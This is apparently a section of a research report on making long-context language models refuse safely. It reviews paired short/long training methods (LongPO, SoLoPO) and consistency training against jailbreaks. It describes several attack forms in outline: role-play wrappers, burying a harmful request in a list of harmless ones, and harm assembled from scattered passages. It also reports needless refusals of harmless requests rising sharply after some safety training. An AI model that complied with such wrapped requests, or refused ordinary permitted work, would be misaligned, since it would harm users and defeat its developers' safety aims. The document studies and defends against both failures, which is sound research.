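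Harmless long inputs are just as important, because they stop a model from treating length as a sign of danger. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Llama model drifted from its usual style in longer harmless conversations. The researchers suspect that a larger and more varied set of harmless prompts would reduce this drift. Meta uses borderline prompts, which sound harmful but aren't, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. A long version might be a report on burglary followed by a request to list the best window locks.

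Beam illustrates the risk of training on too few harmless examples. Its reinforcement learning for safety used one harmless task for every five harmful ones, and every multi-turn task included at least one harmful turn. During this stage, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Combining the two teacher models later recovered most of the lost compliance but lost about half of the gain in refusals. The finished model complied with only 81.5% of the harmless requests in the safety test, though it refused just 2.3% of ordinary chat prompts. The chat test excluded prompts over 5,000 words, so it doesn't show how often Beam refuses long harmless inputs.

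The right balance probably also depends on model size. Meta found that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to be comparably safe. When Reflection enlarged its safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data, needless refusals fell by almost half, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Mixes tuned on the small models in the LongSafety experiments may therefore be wrong for much larger ones.

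The ten-million-token budget is too small to cover every combination of these properties. Three positions, three shares, four tasks, three conversation lengths and a harmful and a harmless version make 216 combinations at each input length, but the budget allows only 34 examples in the longest band. A developer could instead choose each property independently at random for every example, replacing the harmful request with a harmless one half the time. Length, position and number of turns would then not predict whether a request is harmful. The developer could also pair short and long versions of the same request, which may reduce the number of long examples that need separate labels.

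## Can paired short and long versions of a request replace long safety data?

Paired versions could probably replace long safety data for requests that call for the same response whatever text surrounds them, but they can't when text far from the request changes the right response. No published study appears to have tested the idea directly. The closest studies either train models on paired short and long inputs but measure ability rather than safety, or train models to refuse consistently but don't vary input length.

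The developer starts with a short request whose safe response is already known, surrounds it with text that shouldn't change that response, and trains the model to respond the same way to both versions. Nobody has to label the long version, because the short version's label also applies to it. Paired training is meant to lower the bound at the end of section six by reducing how often added text changes the model's response.

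### How LongPO builds and uses its pairs

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongPO*, used pairs to extend the usable input length of two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model produces its own training data:

1. Pick a random chunk of at most 32,000 tokens from a long document.
2. Have the model write an instruction based on the chunk.
3. Have it respond to the instruction with only the chunk as context. Call this input x_S and the response y_S.
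4. Have it respond to the same instruction with the whole document as context. Call this input x_L and the response y_L.
5. Train the model to prefer y_S to y_L when it has the whole document.

The last step assumes that the model responds better when it has less text to search, but the procedure doesn't check this for individual pairs. Step 2 also prompts the model for questions about the entire document, although the model has only a chunk of it, so some of the preferred responses are probably incomplete.

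Let f(y | x) be the probability of response y to input x under the model in training, and f₀(y | x) the same probability under the starting model. The loss on a pair is −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and

m = β ln[ f(y_S | x_L) / f₀(y_S | x_S) ] − β ln[ f(y_L | x_L) / f₀(y_L | x_S) ]

Raising m makes y_S more likely and y_L less likely on the long input. For the denominators, LongPO uses the starting model's probabilities on the short input. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard method of this kind, would use the starting model's probabilities on the long input, where that model is unreliable. LongPO's constraint pulls the trained model's behaviour on long inputs towards the starting model's behaviour on short ones, and is meant to protect short-input ability.

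Mistral-7B had three rounds of training, at up to 128,000, 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and each round's model generated the data for the next. Its average score on ∞Bench, a test with inputs of over 100,000 tokens, rose from 13.8 to 39.3 after the first round and 41.2 after the third. With the same data, DPO reached only 25.6 and ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses reached 30.0. Mistral's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with short questions, barely changed (59.2 before training, 59.5 after the third round), whereas DPO and ordinary fine-tuning lowered short-input scores. The other main test, RULER, stops at 128,000 tokens, so there is little evidence of good performance at 512,000.

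None of these tests measures refusals. Chen and colleagues also removed "censored" responses from the training data. These were probably refusals, in which case they filtered out the behaviour that safety training would need to carry over.

### The theorem behind SoLoPO

*SoLoPO* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into two parts. A model should learn from short inputs which response is better, and learn to score a response the same way on short and long inputs.

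In preference training, the score r(x, y) comes from the model's own probabilities. Let y⁺ be the better response and y⁻ the worse one. The average loss is

L_{η,γ}(x) = E[ g( η · ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − γ ) ) ]

where η scales the gap between the scores, γ is a required margin and g is a convex function, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. Theorem 1 states that

L_{η,γ}(x_L) ≤ ⅓ · ( L_{3η,γ/3}(x_S) + E[ s( 3η · |r(x_S, y) − r(x_L, y)| ) ] )

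The loss on long inputs is therefore at most a third of the sum of a loss on short inputs and a penalty for scoring the same response differently on the short and long versions of a request. The function s, which depends on g, converts the difference in score into this penalty.

The proof splits the gap on the long input into three parts:

r(x_L, y⁺) − r(x_L, y⁻) = [ r(x_L, y⁺) − r(x_S, y⁺) ] + [ r(x_S, y⁺) − r(x_S, y⁻) ] + [ r(x_S, y⁻) − r(x_L, y⁻) ]

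The middle part is the gap on the short input, and the outer parts measure how much the added text changes each score. Because g is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values, which gives the factor of one third.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. One is that the short input contains everything in the long input that matters for the task. The other is that extra text never makes it easier to tell the better response from the worse one:

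P(y⁺ better than y⁻ | x_L) ≤ P(y⁺ better than y⁻ | x_S)

Sun and colleagues checked the second assumption with a trained model's scores. It held for 81% of pairs when they extended 4,000-token inputs to 8,000 tokens, and for 90% to 96% at lengths from 16,000 to 32,000.

As a guarantee, the theorem is weak. For DPO, with η = 1 and γ = 0, it becomes

L(x_L) ≤ ⅓ · L₃(x_S) + E|r(x_S, y) − r(x_L, y)| + ⅔ ln 2

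where L₃ is the loss with the score gap tripled. Even if the first two terms vanish, the limit is 0.46. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives the better response a 63% chance has a loss of 0.46. But if a model scores every response identically on both inputs, its two losses are equal, so the true loss can be close to zero.

A simpler argument gives a tighter limit for DPO. The slope of −ln σ never exceeds 1 in size, so the loss on a pair can't change by more than the score gap does. For any fixed set of pairs, the long-input loss is therefore at most the short-input loss plus the average sizes of the changes in the two responses' scores. This limit supports the same training method and has no leftover constant.

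### SoLoPO's objective, results and savings

The training objective follows the theorem but applies the penalty only to the better response:

loss = preference loss on short inputs + α · |r(x_S, y⁺) − r(x_L, y⁺)|

With DPO, the penalty is proportional to |ln f(y⁺ | x_S) − ln f(y⁺ | x_L)|. Suppose a refusal has a probability of 90% on the short input and 30% on the long one. The penalty disappears if the long-input probability rises to 90% or if the short-input probability falls to 30%. The preference loss on short inputs discourages the second outcome. For safety training, comparing with a frozen copy of the model, as LongPO does, would be more prudent.

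The researchers built 5,000 training examples from questions that require facts from several documents. The short inputs averaged 1,100 tokens, and the researchers added unrelated documents to make long versions averaging 7,500. They used known answers to check which response was better, which LongPO does not do. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average score on RULER questions at lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. SimPO and ORPO are other preference methods.

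| Training | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Short pairs only | 56.6 | 56.0 | 57.1 |
| Long pairs only | 62.2 | 57.5 | 55.1 |
| SoLoPO | 62.8 | 63.9 | 65.1 |

SoLoPO clearly beat training on long pairs when used with SimPO and ORPO, but hardly at all with DPO. Its lead with DPO was larger at 32,000 tokens (57.7 against 53.2), more than four times the average training length. Training on short pairs alone produced 60% to 67% of SoLoPO's gain. Huang and colleagues found a similar share for short safety examples, but the tasks have little in common and the match may be a coincidence.

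SoLoPO also trains faster than ordinary preference training, with reported reductions in training time of 26% to 52%, depending on the method and length. Each step processes the long input once and the short one twice, while ordinary preference training processes the long input twice. On the same hardware, the longest input that fitted in memory rose from 9,000 to 19,000 tokens. Like LongPO, SoLoPO was tested only on ability, not safety.

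### A valid pair and an invalid pair

Whether either method would transfer to safety depends on the added text.

| | Valid pair | Invalid pair |
|---|---|---|
| Short input | How to get into a neighbour's flat while she is away | The most of a medicine someone can take in a day |
| Added text | 7,000 tokens of encyclopedia articles about rivers | Forty earlier messages, in one of which the user says they intend to harm themselves |
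| Right response to the short input | Decline, and suggest ringing the neighbour or building manager | Give the dose on the label and warn against exceeding it |
| Right response to the long input | The same | Withhold the dose, talk about the danger and point to help |
| What the pair teaches | To decline wherever the request appears | To ignore the disclosure |

LongPO would handle the invalid pair especially badly. Its preferred response is the one the model gave without the earlier messages, which is the label dose. If the model noticed the disclosure in the full conversation and responded safely, LongPO would mark that safe response as the worse one. The error would also get extra weight, because the loss gives the most weight to pairs with the lowest m, and when training begins these are usually the pairs in which the added text changed the response most.

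SoLoPO's second assumption wouldn't rule out the problem either. Suppose giving the label dose has a 95% chance of being the better response to the bare question but a 5% chance after the disclosure. Since 5% is less than 95%, the inequality holds even though the right response has reversed. Only the first assumption excludes this pair, because the short input omits the disclosure, which changes the right response.

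The developer can repair the pair by putting the disclosure in the short version as well. The model then learns to give the same supportive response whether the disclosure comes one message earlier or forty. It is safer to build such pairs by adding text known to be irrelevant to a complete short case than by cutting down real conversations, which could remove the sentence that matters. Topic is a poor guide to relevance. A long report on burglary wouldn't change the right response to the question about the flat, but a short note from the neighbour asking the user to collect a spare key and water her plants might.

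Harm that arises only from combining passages needs the same care. If three messages are harmless separately but harmful together, the short version must contain all three, and the model must already refuse it, which it often won't. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with extra safety training. Both refused every harmful request stated outright but were less reliable when they had to piece the aim together from fragments. Needless refusals on a separate test also rose, from 1.6% to 36% for one version and 41% for the other. When the model responds unsafely to the short version, pairing has no safe response to copy, so someone has to write one.

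### Consistency training for safety

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of pairing against jailbreaks, matching plain harmful requests with versions wrapped in role-play or similar framing. One kind of wrapper hid the request in a long list of harmless ones, which is close to padding. The researchers kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but complied with the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 pairs per model.

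They compared two methods. One trains the model to answer the wrapped request with the response it gave to the plain one. The other trains the model's internal activations on the wrapped request to match those on the plain one.

| Model and training | Successful attacks, ClearHarm | Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
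|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Matching responses | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Matching responses | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Matching activations | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

Matching responses stopped far more attacks, but Gemini's refusals of harmless WildJailbreak requests rose from about 2% to 27%. There were only 105 of these requests, all written to look harmful, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. The rise probably happened because every training pair called for a refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would help. These examples would be even more important with padded pairs, because without them the model could learn to treat length itself as a warning sign.

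Matching activations has another drawback for long inputs. Training was unstable when the researchers matched activations at every token, so they matched only the text that ends both versions. If a long document follows the request, that shared ending may be only the marker that closes the input.

Consistency training also depends on the short responses being safe, because the model learns to copy them. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method could make a model consistently unsafe, and *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that it can worsen misbehaviour a model already has. Developers would have to check the short responses before using them as targets.

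### Newer methods and the question of length

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) let the model write its own response to the wrapped request. A frozen copy of the model, given the plain request, then scores each token of that response, and training reduces the difference between the two models' scores. As with DAgger in section eight, the model trains on its own behavior instead of on fixed examples.

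On a fixed set of jailbreaks, this method and the older response matching each cut the attack success rate from 32–38% to 4% or less. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded on about 12% of harmful requests against Qwen3-4B and 4% against Qwen3-8B after response matching, compared with 0% and 1% after the new method. On gpt-oss-20b, the two methods protected against attacks about equally well, but response matching caused many more needless refusals and reduced accuracy on three general tests to single digits. In a separate experiment on safety warnings, the new method also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on harmless prompts, from 0.89 to 0.81.

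Neither study breaks down refusals by input length, and Han and colleagues list long-context reasoning among the abilities they did not test. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying length. It placed up to 32 biographical facts about a historical or fictional figure before a question. Each fact was innocuous, but together they could lead a model to answer as that figure. Response matching eliminated this at every number of facts tested, including for figures absent from training. It also kept a model's replies calm through 20 turns of repeated rejection. Three methods that match internal states instead made the replies more distressed and weakened refusals of harmful requests. Thirty-two facts are still a short input, so the study does not show what happens at 30,000 tokens.

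An update very similar to Han and colleagues' already works on long documents. In *OPSDL* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the model responds to a long document, and the same model scores each token of the response given only the relevant chunk. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 25.1 to 73.8, compared with 61.3 for LongPO on the same data. LongPO also failed to converge on 14- and 32-billion-parameter models in the paper's tests. These results again measure ability rather than safety, but the method would need few changes to use harmful and harmless requests instead of document questions.

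### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would train one copy of a model on short safety examples, a second on padded pairs and a third on natural long safety examples. All three would also train on the same general long data. A fourth copy would train only on that general data, as a control that Huang and colleagues' comparison lacked. Half the safety requests in each set should be harmless.

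The budgets should be equal, but the result may depend on how they are measured, such as in tokens or labeling time. The next table uses invented figures. Short examples have 500 tokens and take two minutes to label, while long ones have 16,000 tokens and take 40 minutes. The padding is text that someone has already checked.

| Safety data | With 20 million tokens | With 1,000 hours of labelling |
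|---|---|---|
| Short examples | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Padded pairs | about 1,200 | 30,000 |
| Natural long examples | 1,250 | 1,500 |

Padded pairs save labelling time but not computing time. For the same number of training tokens, they provide no more examples than natural long data and probably less variety. Researchers should therefore compare the two at equal labelling time and again at equal training tokens.

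Training inputs would be at most 16,000 tokens long, and test inputs would be 1,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens long. Intermediate lengths are needed because safety may not decline steadily as inputs grow. In *LongGuard*, the classifier NemotronGuard V2 caught 64% of unsafe inputs at about 256 words, 17% at about 4,000 and 25% at about 32,000. The tests should also use kinds of padding absent from training. Hadeliya and colleagues found that agents performed best with coherent text as padding, worse with random tokens and worst with descriptions of other tasks.

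Each length would need three sets of cases:

- **Irrelevant text:** harmful requests and matched harmless ones, with padding that changes neither response.
- **Changed meaning:** requests whose right response depends on a distant passage, including some that the passage makes harmless.
- **Scattered harm:** requests that are harmful only when the model combines several passages.

The main measure for the first set would be the difference in refusal rate between harmful and matched harmless requests, as in section two. To reliably detect a fall in safety rate from 90% to 85%, each copy would need about 700 harmful cases at each length. Each dataset would also need several training runs, because models with almost the same training loss can differ widely on longer inputs.

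Training on padded pairs will probably work well when the added text is irrelevant, because the short request's label still applies. If padded pairs match natural long data on these cases at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, developers could reserve human readers for conversations in which context changes the response. The main danger is that the model learns from the pairs to disregard context it needs. This would show up if the copy trained on padded pairs did worse on the changed-meaning cases than the copy with no safety data.
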